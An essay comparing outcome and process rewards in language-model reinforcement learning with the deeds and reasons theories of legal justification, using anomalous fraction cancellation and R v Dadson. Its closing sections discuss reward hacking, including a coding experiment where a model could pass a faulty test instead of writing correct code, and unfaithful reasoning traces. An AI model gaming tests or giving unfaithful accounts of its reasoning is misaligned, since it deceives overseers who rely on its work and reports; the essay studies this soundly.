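# Rewarding Answers or Rewarding Reasoning: Outcome and Process Training Signals Compared with the Deeds and Reasons Theories of Justification

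## How models are rewarded for answers and for reasoning steps

Companies train language models partly by scoring what the models write. The score can depend on the final answer or on the reasoning that leads to it, and an old example of bad arithmetic shows the difference. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is wrong because digits are not factors. The same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, when its true value is 9/16.

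Mathematicians call the trick anomalous cancellation. Weisstein, in *Anomalous Cancellation*, lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which it works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) describes it as a "mathematically inaccurate method" that merely appears to succeed by accident. People who know better can still miss the error. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once "simplified" 16/64 this way while teaching probability to engineering students. No student commented for more than a minute and a half.

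Anyone who marks work that contains both reasoning and an answer has to decide what to give marks for. Developers of language models make this decision at a very large scale, and their marks change the model. Criminal lawyers have a similar dispute about people who do what the circumstances justify but for a bad reason.

### How a score changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw weighted by those probabilities picks one. A model asked the same question several times will therefore usually give different answers.

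Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses that variation. A system makes attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training language models, introduces the idea with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a *reward* of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing on or off at a given temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many rounds of trial and error the policy becomes sensible.

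For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The usual setup treats the whole response as a single action and gives it a single reward. Unlike the thermostat, the model has already learned a great deal from predicting text before this training begins, so developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

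Many current models write out some reasoning, called a *trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by asking two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a short poem about a goldfish. The older model, V3, writes the poem immediately. The reasoning model, R1, first writes several paragraphs of planning, with images of bowls, verbs for the way a fish moves, and a reminder to avoid clichés. On harder problems, a trace can run to thousands of tokens.

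Lambert describes the training of such models as a repeated cycle. The developer samples several answers to each of many questions, takes gradient steps towards the correct ones, and then returns to the same questions. A gradient step is a small change to the model's internal numbers that makes a given text more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples passes over its data once or twice, but this kind of training may pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, so whatever earns a reward can earn it repeatedly.

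How far each attempt moves the model depends on how it compares with the others. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a common version, in which the developer samples a group of attempts at one prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts that score above the group average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Comparing attempts within a group also corrects for difficulty, since the same score may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on an easy sum.

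Suppose a model makes four attempts at simplifying 16/64. One divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the sixes and also gets 1/4. The other two get 1/3 and 3/8. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the valid division and the digit-striking equally.

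That encouragement also reaches the method, because the update covers the whole text. In the basic form that Bista gives, the training signal for an attempt is

$$(R - b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $b$ a baseline such as the group average. Each term in the sum is the direction that would make one token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the same number, $R - b$, multiplies every term. The tokens that spell out "strike the sixes" therefore get the same weight as the tokens that state the answer.

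Lambert writes that the algorithm raises the likelihood of behaviours that are *correlated* with correct answers. On 16/64 alone, digit-striking correlates with success as strongly as division does. On a broad set of fractions, it would mostly earn 0, and training would make it less likely. How much this protects a developer depends on how often a bad method reaches the right answer on the problems used.

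### Where the score comes from

In its simplest form, a *verifier* is a program that checks an answer. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It lists the primes, adds them, and puts 77 in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A few lines of code extract the number and compare it with the known answer, and the reward is 1 if they match. The extraction works, in his words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

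For computer code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on inputs with known outputs. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers should return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is often 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Other verifiers include proof checkers for formal mathematics and simulators for engineering plans.

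Much of what people ask of a language model has no such check. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which a grader has to judge for clarity and helpfulness as well as accuracy. For such requests, developers use a *reward model*, a second model that they train to score any text, typically using people's choices between pairs of responses. Usage varies a little. Bista counts learned graders as verifiers too, while *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, contrasts the deterministic program with the learned model.

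The guide recommends the program wherever a task allows one. A program takes little compute and returns the same score every time, and a developer can work out what it rewards. A reward model is an approximation, and training tends to push the model being trained toward outputs where that approximation is wrong. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that a program's reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, and that on hard problems correct answers may be so rare that the model receives little signal.

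Training against checkers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and his colleagues coined in 2024. They first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but many tasks have a reliable test and no single true answer. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. A program can in principle check intermediate arithmetic as easily as a final number, but *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares reward schemes for small models on mathematics, observes that recent RLVR studies reward the final answer almost exclusively.

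### The two formulas, applied to 16/64

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or result. With $x$ for the problem and $y$ for the answer, its simplest form is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A *process reward* depends on the steps in the trace. If the trace has $n$ steps and step $k$ receives the score $s_k$, Bista's version adds the scores up:

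$$R_{\text{process}} = s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n$$

The score $s_k$ rates step $k$ given the problem and the steps up to that point. These scores usually come from a *process reward model*, which developers train to score reasoning steps. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the two rewards, notes that outcome rewards are reliable when the verifier is trustworthy but do not directly show which steps helped. It describes process rewards as a finer signal that relies on a learned grader, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit.

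Besides adding step scores, there are other ways to combine them, and *ScalePRM* (2025) tries several. One uses only the grading model's verdict on the whole solution after checking the steps. Another supplements that verdict with the share of steps that are correct. A third scores each step +1 or −1, averages the scores, and combines the average with the overall verdict in a ratio of one to four.

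The choice matters even for a problem as simple as reducing 16/64. The digit-striking solution has three steps. The first states the fraction, the second strikes the six from top and bottom because it appears in both, and the third concludes that 1/4 remains. Suppose a careful grader gives 1 to a valid step, meaning one that follows from what precedes it, and 0 to any other. The three steps then score 1, 0 and 1. The last step is valid because 1/4 is what remains once the sixes are struck. The table compares this solution with a correct one and with a third attempt, which correctly decides to divide top and bottom by 16 but then writes 1/3 by mistake. The single verdict on a solution is 1 only if every step is valid.

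| Solution | Final answer | Outcome reward | Sum of step scores | Share of valid steps | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Strike out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Divide both by 16, with a slip | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |

The outcome reward gives the digit-striker the same score as the student who divided correctly, and a higher score than the one who understood the method but slipped. All three process rewards give the digit-striker a lower score than the student who divided correctly and the same score as the one who slipped. But padding can inflate a plain sum. Adding two true but irrelevant remarks to the digit-striking solution (for example, that 64 is even and that 16 is smaller than 64) raises its total from 2 to 4, above the 3 that the correct solution earns. Padding also raises the share of valid steps, but only to 4/5,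 which is still below the correct solution's 1. The single verdict stays at 0 however long the solution grows.

Bista lists this symptom, a correct answer with invalid reasoning, among the common failures of reasoning models, names outcome-only reward as the likely cause, and suggests looking to a process verifier or a proof checker. The suggestion is sensible, but the value of a process reward depends on the judgement behind the step scores. The scores in the table assume a grader who notices that the strike is illegitimate, and a lecture room of engineering students did not object to it for a minute and a half.

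### The legal comparison and the two questions

Criminal law separates two kinds of defence that a defendant may raise after admitting the act. A *justification* is a claim that the act was permissible in the circumstances, although it fits the definition of an offence. An example is injuring an attacker in self-defence. A defendant who offers an *excuse* concedes that the act was not permissible but denies being to blame for it. A standard example is duress, where someone commits a crime because another person credibly threatens to kill them.

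A dispute about justification resembles the question of how to mark 16/64. On the *deeds theory*, an act is justified if the facts justify it, whatever the actor believed or wanted. On the *reasons theory*, the actor must have done it for a justifying reason. Outcome rewards resemble the deeds theory and process rewards the reasons theory, though the resemblance may not hold when either the rewards or the theories are examined more closely.

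Developers need to know which signal better avoids reinforcing correct answers reached by invalid means. Experiments can answer this, at least in domains where someone can check the steps. However, a model might produce 1/4 because 16/64 often appeared beside 1/4 in its training text, and still write out a division of both numbers by 16 above the answer. Every step would be valid and would get full marks in the table's process scores, but the trace would not be faithful, because it would not show what actually produced the answer. This raises the question of whether a trace gives access to the model's reasons at all.

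## The legal dispute over right acts done for wrong reasons

The famous case in this legal dispute is *R v Dadson*, which an English court decided in 1850. Dadson was a constable guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. When a man named Waters ran off with some of it, Dadson shot him in the leg. At the time, the law allowed a constable to shoot at an escaping felon if he could not stop him any other way. But stealing wood was a felony only for someone who already had convictions for it. Waters had such convictions, but Dadson did not know about them.

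The court held that the shooting was not justified because, in a passage quoted in Westen's *Unwitting Justification* (2018), "the fact that Waters was committing a felony was not known to the prisoner". Facts that could have justified the shot existed, but Dadson got no benefit from them. The jurist Glanville Williams later complained that the law of completed crimes governs conduct, "not purity of intention", a remark Gardner quotes in *Justifications and Reasons*.

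Westen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that any theorist can document a second real instance, and he concedes that the issue matters little in practice. Theorists keep returning to it because it affects how they define a crime. They usually divide a crime into the wrong done, such as a death or a wound, and the culpability of the person who did it, which depends on what that person intended, knew or should have realised. If Dadson's ignorance made his shot unjustified, the wrong itself depends partly on what was in his mind.

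### Four combinations of deed and reason

A deed can be right or wrong, and so can the reason for it, which gives four cases. Hurd's *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (1999) sorts actions in nearly the same way, by whether the act was wrong and whether the actor was culpable. The woman and the meter reader in the table come from her article.

| Deed | Reason | Example | Deeds theory | Reasons theory |
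|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A woman shoots a man who is about to kill her, in order to stop him | Justified | Justified |
| Right | Wrong | Dadson shoots a felon whom he takes for a petty thief | Justified | Not justified |
| Wrong | Right | A woman shoots a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he means to kill her, but he has come to read the meter | Not justified, but excused | Justified on some versions, excused on others |
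| Wrong | Wrong | A man shoots a harmless rival out of jealousy | Not justified | Not justified |

Dadson's case is one of *unknowing justification*, because he commits what looks like an offence without knowing the facts that would justify it. The case of the woman who shoots the meter reader is one of *mistaken justification*, because she acts on a false belief in facts that would justify the shooting.

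Her case divides the people who think reasons matter. Kent Greenawalt, the American law professor whom Hurd criticises, holds that an act is justified if the actor had good reasons for it at the time, so a reasonable mistake does not remove the justification. He accepts the awkward consequence that the meter reader, who has done nothing wrong, may shoot back, so two people may be trying to kill each other and both be justified. George Fletcher, another American theorist, argues that this is logically impossible, because if one side in a conflict is justified, the other cannot be. Others who require a good reason also require the facts to be as the actor believes, so they would excuse the woman but not consider her act justified.

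### Robinson's case for judging the deed

Paul Robinson has defended the deeds theory since 1975. *Competing Theories of Justification* (Robinson, 1996) starts from the point that a justified act still causes the harm that the offence prohibits. A person who burns down a cornfield to make a firebreak has still destroyed the cornfield. The act is justified because the harm it avoids, or the good it advances, outweighs the damage.

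Whether one harm outweighs another depends on the facts. The firebreak saves the town whether the person who lit it was thinking of the town or of revenge on the farmer. So if an act is justified because it avoids a greater harm, the person's motive doesn't affect whether it is justified.

Robinson's other main premise is that citizens and courts need different legal rules. Citizens need rules of conduct, such as the rule that a person under attack may hit back. Courts need rules for deciding whether to blame a particular defendant, for example one who mistakenly believed that someone was attacking him. Robinson places justifications among the rules of conduct because they define what anyone may do in given circumstances. If conduct avoids a greater harm, the rest of us would happily tolerate it in the same circumstances again. What the defendant believed or wanted belongs to the later question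 of blame.

He argues that the deeds theory gives fairer results. He also thinks it would be the better theory even if both theories led to the same verdicts, because it separates the questions that decide these cases and makes it easier to tell the public what the law permits.

Hurd gives this separation a philosophical basis. She defines wrongdoing as doing an act that the best moral theory forbids. Morality prohibits killing, for example, and a person who only thinks about killing has not yet done what it prohibits. She defines culpability as intending a wrongful act, knowing that one will do it, or failing to infer from the available evidence that one will. Criminal law already separates the two when it defines offences, since a prosecutor must prove both the prohibited act and the guilty state of mind. Hurd wants the law of defences to separate them too.

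Her main argument is that Greenawalt's view is circular. Suppose an act is justified if and only if the actor reasonably believes that it is justified. To hold that belief, the actor needs some idea of what makes an act justified, and that idea cannot consist only of "my believing it". Calling the belief reasonable also requires some fact for the evidence to bear on. A jury can ask whether the woman reasonably thought she had to shoot only if it already knows when shooting someone is permissible.

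This is a good argument against treating reasonable belief as the whole of justification. It has less force against theories like Fletcher's and Gardner's, which require that the justifying facts exist and that the actor act on them, because those theories have an independent account of what the actor's belief is about.

### Fletcher's reply and Gardner's matching reasons

Fletcher answered Robinson in his 1975 article *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*. According to Hurd, Fletcher agrees with Robinson that a justification concerns whether the act was right. But he also requires the actor to believe that the justifying circumstances exist, and Hurd finds this combination odd.

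In an essay written for the same volume as Robinson's 1996 chapter, Gardner argues for requiring both. He distinguishes a *normative reason*, which is a fact that counts in favour of an act, from a *motivating reason*, which is the reason for which someone acts. (His own terms are guiding and explanatory reasons.) In 1850, the fact that Waters was a felon was a normative reason for shooting at him, but it was not Dadson's motivating reason because he didn't know about it. Gardner holds that an act is justified only if the actor's motivating reason is also a normative reason for the act, and the reasons against the act do not defeat it.

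Acting for one undefeated reason is enough to meet the requirement. In a short restatement of *Justifications and Reasons*, he imagines choosing between mowing the lawn and finishing a paper. It is a nice day, the grass needs cutting, he could do with the exercise, and someone has asked him to do it. If these reasons together outweigh the case for staying indoors, each of them is undefeated, and he is justified in mowing the lawn for any one of them, even if he does not think about the rest. But if he mows at daybreak to annoy his neighbours, wrongly believing that they deserve it, he is not justified, however many good reasons he could have acted on.

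Gardner concedes to Robinson that normative reasons exist to guide what people do, and that in most cases they do not also govern why people do it. But a reason can guide conduct only by motivating someone. He therefore proposes a general principle of rationality, that one should always act for some undefeated reason. He defends it by its results, arguing that people who follow it will do what they ought to do more reliably than people who act for other reasons.

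He argues that a defendant therefore gains nothing by citing a good reason on which she did not act, because she must still name an undefeated reason on which she did act, and once she has, the other reason adds nothing. But reasons against an act count whether or not the actor had them in mind, since nobody can act for a reason against what she is doing. So bad side effects can count against an act, while good effects count in its favour only if the actor intended them.

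A criminal prohibition makes the requirement stricter. In law, it defeats all the reasons for doing the prohibited act, and a justificatory defence allows a few specified reasons to count again, such as self-defence and the prevention of crime. To use the defence, the defendant must have acted for one of those reasons. On Gardner's reading of *Dadson*, Waters had to be a felon and Dadson had to know or believe it, because he could not otherwise have fired for that reason. Even a constable who knew about the felony would fail Gardner's test if he fired out of personal hatred.

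Gardner then considers an argument that resembles Robinson's. It holds that justifications are rules that guide citizens, and that a citizen who follows one acts because the law allows it, so the law cannot also require some other motive. Gardner replies that a justification is only a permission. The reason to injure an attacker is the attack, not the permission to injure him. Citizens do not follow justifications in the way they follow prohibitions, so he doubts that justifications are rules of conduct at all.

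He also addresses an idea he finds in Robinson's earlier work, that if criminal law is designed to prevent harm, it doesn't matter why someone prevented it. He answers that motives should matter even in a legal system whose only aim is to prevent harm, because people who act in self-defence will prevent harm more reliably than people who act out of spite in the same situations.

That answer gives people a good reason to attend to the right features of their situation, but it does not show that a spiteful person who did prevent a greater harm acted without justification on that occasion. A deeds theorist can accept everything Gardner says about reliability and still treat the spite as a matter of blame rather than justification.

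The theories are closer than they look on two points. Gardner agrees with the deeds theorists that the woman in the meter reader case has an excuse, because she acted on a justified belief that she had a justification, which is how he defines this kind of excuse. He also accepts that a legal system may write an exception into the definition of an offence. A defendant who falls within the exception has committed no offence and has nothing to justify, so her motive is irrelevant.

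### Attempt or completed crime

The deeds theory need not let a malicious killer go free if her victim turns out to be dangerous. Westen shows why with an example he borrows from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she does not like his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder an innocent business rival there, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it.

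Westen imagines two jurisdictions that both define murder as an unlawful killing with malice, with "unlawful" meaning "without justification". Jill is guilty of murder in the jurisdiction where justification depends on what the actor believed, but not in the one where it depends on the facts.

Both jurisdictions also follow the rule on attempts in the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft statute. Under that rule, a person is guilty of an attempt if she acts with the state of mind the crime requires and does something she believes will cause the prohibited result. Jill meant to kill Earl and believed nothing justified it, so she is guilty of attempted murder in both places, even though Earl is dead. Hurd proposes the same solution for Sue, who hunts down David to kill him and fires just as he takes aim at her, with neither suspecting the other.

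So both sides can convict Jill, but they disagree about which crime she committed. The answer affects her sentence, because legal systems punish at least some failed attempts less severely than completed crimes. Westen concludes that the dispute depends on why legal systems punish those attempts less, a question he says both sides have strangely ignored.

He takes his answer from Plato's *Laws*. Someone who does everything she thinks necessary to commit a murder deserves the same punishment whether or not she succeeds, because luck makes no difference to what she deserves. But a community grieves over a murder and regrets that it happened, while a failed attempt leaves it relieved. Punishment expresses these reactions, so the community may give the person who failed a lighter punishment than she deserves, for its own sake and not for hers.

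The argument favours convicting Jill of attempt. She deserves a murderer's punishment, but an innocent man is alive because of her shot, and anyone who had known all the facts beforehand would have wanted her to fire. Westen extends the point to cases that bring neither relief nor regret. In one, two armed enemies meet by chance and draw on each other at the same instant, and the woman fires first, killing the man. He would otherwise have killed her, so the community has no reason to wish she had missed.

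The argument leads to a different result when the community does have something to regret. In another of Westen's examples, a bomber crew of five is about to destroy a military target, which will save a hundred civilians but kill five villagers nearby. The villagers shoot the plane down in revenge for an earlier bomb that killed some animals, without realising that its next run would have killed them. Westen is inclined to think that villagers who knew of the danger would be permitted to fire. Yet the outcome is 105 deaths (the crew and the civilians) instead of five, and he allows that the villagers who fired without knowing of the danger should arguably receive the full punishment for homicide.

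This example weakens the link between his argument and the deeds theory. If the facts permitted the villagers to fire, a deeds theorist should convict them only of an attempt, whereas Plato's reasoning points towards the full penalty. His reasoning depends on whether the community is sorry about the outcome, which usually but not always corresponds to whether the deed was justified.

Steinhoff, who thinks that a person acting in self-defence must know that the justifying facts exist, raises several objections to the deeds theory. One is that the attempt solution is incoherent, because it makes a single act both justified self-defence and unjustified attempted murder. Westen replies that attempt is a crime of intent and that the act is mainly evidence of the intent. Suppose a shopkeeper shoots at a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The police arrive, notice a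 fire in a nearby apartment house and save many families. The shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder, because his crime was complete before any good came of it.

Steinhoff also objects that the theory gives people no guidance. Under it, whether someone may fire at random into a full theatre depends on whom he hits. Westen answers that he and Steinhoff would both warn this man not to try to kill people whom he believes, or ought to know, he has no justification for killing. They would disagree only about what to charge him with afterwards.

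Westen refines the theory in response to a third objection. Self-defence requires that the force be necessary, and Steinhoff points out that some gentler means nearly always exists in principle. For example, Jill could have fired at the exact moment and angle needed to knock Earl's bullet out of the air. If only the facts matter, almost no killing is necessary. Westen replies that necessity depends on what the actor was likely to be able to do, given the probabilities at the time and what society knows when it judges the act. This standard is sensible and does not depend on what Jill herself knew, but it makes this version of the deeds theory rely on a judgement of probability as well as on what actually happened.

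### Two killings and an operation

In *Justification and Motivation*, Edwards (2023; in print 2026) accepts that motives matter and asks what kind of motive is good enough. He assumes that a person who is culpable for an act was not justified in doing it, and that a person is culpable when her reasoning gives too little weight to the interests of the people the act affects.

In a case Edwards calls Defender 1, a woman kills someone competing with her for a lucrative promotion. Unknown to her, the killing saves many innocent people. Under the deeds theory, she is justified if she saves enough of them. But she treated a better job as a sufficient reason to kill, and the people she saved played no part in her reasoning. She is culpable, and Edwards concludes that the deeds theory is wrong.

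Edwards's conclusion depends on his opening assumption. He does not argue for it in the article, though he notes that Gardner and the criminal law theorist Andrew Simester accept it. Hurd does not, because she has a separate category for acts that are culpable but right. She could agree with everything Edwards says about the woman's character and still call the killing a justified act by a culpable person.

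Defender 2, a case Edwards takes from Simester, is a problem for Gardner's account. A man attacks a woman, intending to push her aside and kill someone standing behind her. She doesn't know anyone is there, and kills him to avoid being pushed. Avoiding a push is a reason to use some force, but a weak one. Saving the bystander's life is a strong reason, and together the two outweigh the reasons against killing the attacker. On Gardner's account, as with the lawn, every reason on the winning side is undefeated, and acting for any one of them is enough for justification. The account therefore implies that the woman is justified in killing the man to avoid being pushed.

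Simester's remedy is to require a *sufficient* reason, one that by itself equals or outweighs the reasons against the act. The push is not a sufficient reason, so the woman is not justified.

Edwards thinks this remedy is still too generous, and Operation 2 is his example. A doctor operates because her patient will otherwise soon die. She regards that as a sufficient reason whether or not the patient consents, so she does not take the steps she should to find out whether the patient does. The patient does consent, and the operation prolongs the patient's life. The doctor's motive is good and, given the consent, strong enough to support the operation by itself. She passes both Simester's test and Gardner's. Yet she ignored the patient's right to decide, and it was only luck that the patient had not refused.

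Edwards therefore proposes three conditions. The actor must act for a reason, that reason must in fact be undefeated, and she must have reasonable grounds for regarding it as undefeated. The doctor fails the last condition because she had no adequate evidence of consent. The woman in Defender 2 fails it too, because she could regard the push as a good enough reason only by giving far too little weight to her attacker's life. She also fails it if she knows about the bystander but does not care, because the bystander still has no place in her reasoning. Edwards believes that Gardner came to accept this view in later work.

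In Operation 1, by contrast, the doctor does everything she should and has adequate evidence of consent, but the patient has not actually consented. The table applies five accounts of justification to the four cases.

| What justification requires | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Operation 1 | Operation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that justify the act (deeds theory) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasonable belief in such facts (Greenawalt) | No | No | Yes | No |
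| Acting for an undefeated reason | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acting for a sufficient reason (Simester) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Acting for an undefeated reason, with reasonable grounds for regarding it as such | No | No | No | No |

Operation 2 is also hard for a deeds theorist who relies on the law of attempts. Jill believed that she was killing without justification, but the doctor need not believe that her patient objects, because she does not care whether the patient does. Westen notes that most jurisdictions convict people of attempt only if they acted with purpose or knowledge, although he thinks that reckless people are morally culpable in the same way. A court that judged the doctor's deed justified might therefore be unable to convict her of attempt.

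One answer is that the doctor has done nothing that needs a justification, because an operation the patient consents to is not a wrong, and nobody can be culpable without having done wrong. Edwards replies that any operation is a harmful invasion of the body, so it always needs a justification, even when the patient consents. A legal system could disagree and make lack of consent part of the definition of the offence. On Gardner's own account, the doctor's motives would then be irrelevant to whether she had committed it.

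Edwards's second argument for his three conditions starts from a comparison between justified action and a basketball shot, rather than from culpability. A shot succeeds if the ball goes through the hoop, but the player deserves credit only if it went in because of her skill, not if a gust of wind carried a bad shot in. He argues that people similarly have an ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and that an act is justified only when it conforms to undefeated reasons because the person used that ability competently.

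The comparison explains Edwards's verdict on an especially awkward case. Suppose someone reasonably but wrongly believes something that would justify her act, while a different fact, unknown to her, does justify it. She has reasoned well and done the right thing, but Edwards says she is not justified, because her good reasoning did not lead to the good result. A deeds theorist can reply that this explains when a person deserves credit, not when an act is justified, just as a basket counts even when the wind helped.

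### What lay people think

Both sides have claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Robinson and Darley (1998) tested these claims experimentally in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification* and concluded that lay intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory but not with the reasons theory. Robinson's later book chapter, *Testing Competing Theories*, also reports that community views fit the deeds theory better.

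Robinson had been arguing for the deeds theory for more than twenty years when he and Darley published their study. Their finding would carry more weight if researchers with no stake in the dispute had obtained it, though that does not make it wrong. The later chapter describes the rival reasons theory as the view that justification depends on the actor's belief, "mistaken or not", that she was justified, which is close to Greenawalt's position. But Gardner, Simester and Edwards all agree with the deeds theorists that the woman who shot the meter reader was not justified, so public agreement on her case would not count against them, and only people's judgements about someone like Jill could.

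## Where the comparison between law and training holds and where it fails

Dadson's shot and the struck-out sixes go wrong in the same way. Waters was a felon and 16/64 does equal 1/4, but neither the constable nor the student relied on anything that supported the result. A developer who scores solutions therefore faces the same combinations of deed and reason that divide criminal lawyers, and has to decide how much to reward each one.

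Pairing the deeds theory with outcome rewards and the reasons theory with process rewards is an analysis, not a settled result in either field. Some published work comes close to it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens AI models to judges, since both extend past examples and general principles to unforeseen cases. In the comparison with *Dadson*, by contrast, the model is the defendant and the developer is the court. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an online post about a small coding experiment, concludes that rewarding "the right outcomes" may not be enough and that developers might also need to "reinforce the right reasons".

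### Four cases and what each signal pays

Fractions can illustrate three of the four cases. A model can simplify 16/64 correctly, strike out the sixes and get the right answer by luck, or strike out the sixes in 36/64 and get 3/4, which is wrong. Fractions can't illustrate a fully reasonable attempt that ends in a wrong answer, because valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The woman who shot the meter reader went wrong because she lacked a fact, and in this fourth case the model must lack one too. Suppose a user gives a model the timetable and asks when a bus will arrive. The model adds the 25-minute journey to the 9:50 departure and answers 10:15. Every step is sound, but roadworks that aren't in the timetable have closed a street, and the bus arrives at 10:30.

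The table shows the rewards under four schemes. One bases the reward only on the answer, one gives 1 if every step is valid, and one gives 1 only if the answer is right and every step is valid. The last column follows *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from an outcome reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty λ from the reward if the answer is right but its steps contain an error. *FAPO* sets λ to 1, so such an answer gets 0.

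| Case | Legal counterpart | Outcome reward | Verdict on the steps | Both required | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid steps (divides 16/64 by 16) | Woman who shoots a killer to stop him | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Right answer, invalid step (strikes the sixes from 16/64) | Dadson, Jill | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, reasonable attempt (trusts the timetable) | Woman who shoots the meter reader | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
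| Wrong answer, invalid step (strikes the sixes from 36/64) | Man who shoots a harmless rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The outcome reward matches the deeds theory in every row. It gives the digit-striker full credit and the bus answer none, however sensible the reasoning behind that answer was.

A process reward matches the reasons theory less closely than it first appears to. It gives the bus answer full reward, as Greenawalt holds that a reasonable mistake leaves the justification intact in the meter reader case. Gardner and Fletcher would deny justification in such a case, because they also require the facts to be right. Their view corresponds to the column that requires both sound steps and a correct answer, so a developer who wants to follow it has to combine a process reward with an outcome reward.

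Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, considers another way of requiring both. On this account, an act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it and the actor would have had an excuse if that reason had been missing. A similar training signal would reward a right answer only if the trace would still have been reasonable if the answer had been wrong. The bus answer would pass this test on a day without roadworks, but the answer reached by striking out the sixes would fail.

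The table simplifies process rewards that average over steps. Both digit-striking solutions have two valid steps out of three, so each earns 2/3 whether its answer is right or wrong.

The 0 in the last column resembles the verdict Westen favours for Jill, attempted murder rather than murder. The value of λ determines which legal position the digit-striker's reward resembles. When λ is 0, the lucky answer earns +1, like a full acquittal. When λ is 2, it earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, which is close to how the court treated Dadson. When λ is 1, it earns 0, halfway between the two.

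The legal and training cases are alike in the size of the penalty or reward, but not in the grounds for it. Jill's conviction for attempt depends on her intent, whereas a student who strikes out the sixes usually thinks the move is allowed. Ding and colleagues penalise the invalid step regardless of why it was made.

The effect of a reward of 0 also depends on the group's average reward. In a group of eight attempts with one sound solution, one lucky one and six wrong ones, the average is −0.625. The lucky solution's 0 is above average, so training makes that solution more likely. With six sound solutions, one lucky one and one wrong one, the average is +0.625, so training makes the lucky solution less likely. Ding and colleagues want this shift because they regard lucky solutions as useful early in training and harmful later. A court, by contrast, should not treat Jill more leniently because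 the other defendants that week were worse.

### Three things that "the model's reasons" may mean

"Right answer, invalid step" describes a piece of text, while the legal cases concern what people knew and wanted. The two are easy to confuse when talking about a model's reasons, because "reasons" may refer to the steps the model wrote, the factors that caused its answer, or the aim it was pursuing.

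One task in the coding experiment shows how a model's written reasoning, what actually produced its code, and its aim can differ. The task is to write a function that returns the smallest of three integers, but a faulty test requires 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. Suppose a model writes the correct function and explains in its trace that the programming language has a built-in command for finding a minimum. That written reasoning may have produced the code, or the model may have reproduced a line that was common in its training text without using the explanation. A model whose aim is a correct function and a model whose aim is to pass the tests would normally write the same code. Only the faulty test separates them, because passing it requires returning 20.

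A process reward directly judges the written steps. A grader can confirm that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 0 without knowing what happened inside the model. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an online essay, describes its author's early guess that the approach must rely on limiting a model's hidden processing, which the author later dropped, at least for the version the essay examines. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue more generally that rewards cannot make a model right for the right reasons, because they apply only to the behaviour that training scores, which includes written reasoning.

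The training update has a similar limit. One commenter on the coding post observes that rewarding a line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write that text again, through whatever internal change most easily achieves this. That change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the text.

Reasons theorists care about both the considerations that led the defendant to act and the aim behind the act. Dadson lacked the right considerations, and Jill lacked the right aim. If either had given the police a flawless account of preventing a crime, a court would have treated it as evidence of their reasons and tested it against other evidence, whereas process training rewards the account itself.

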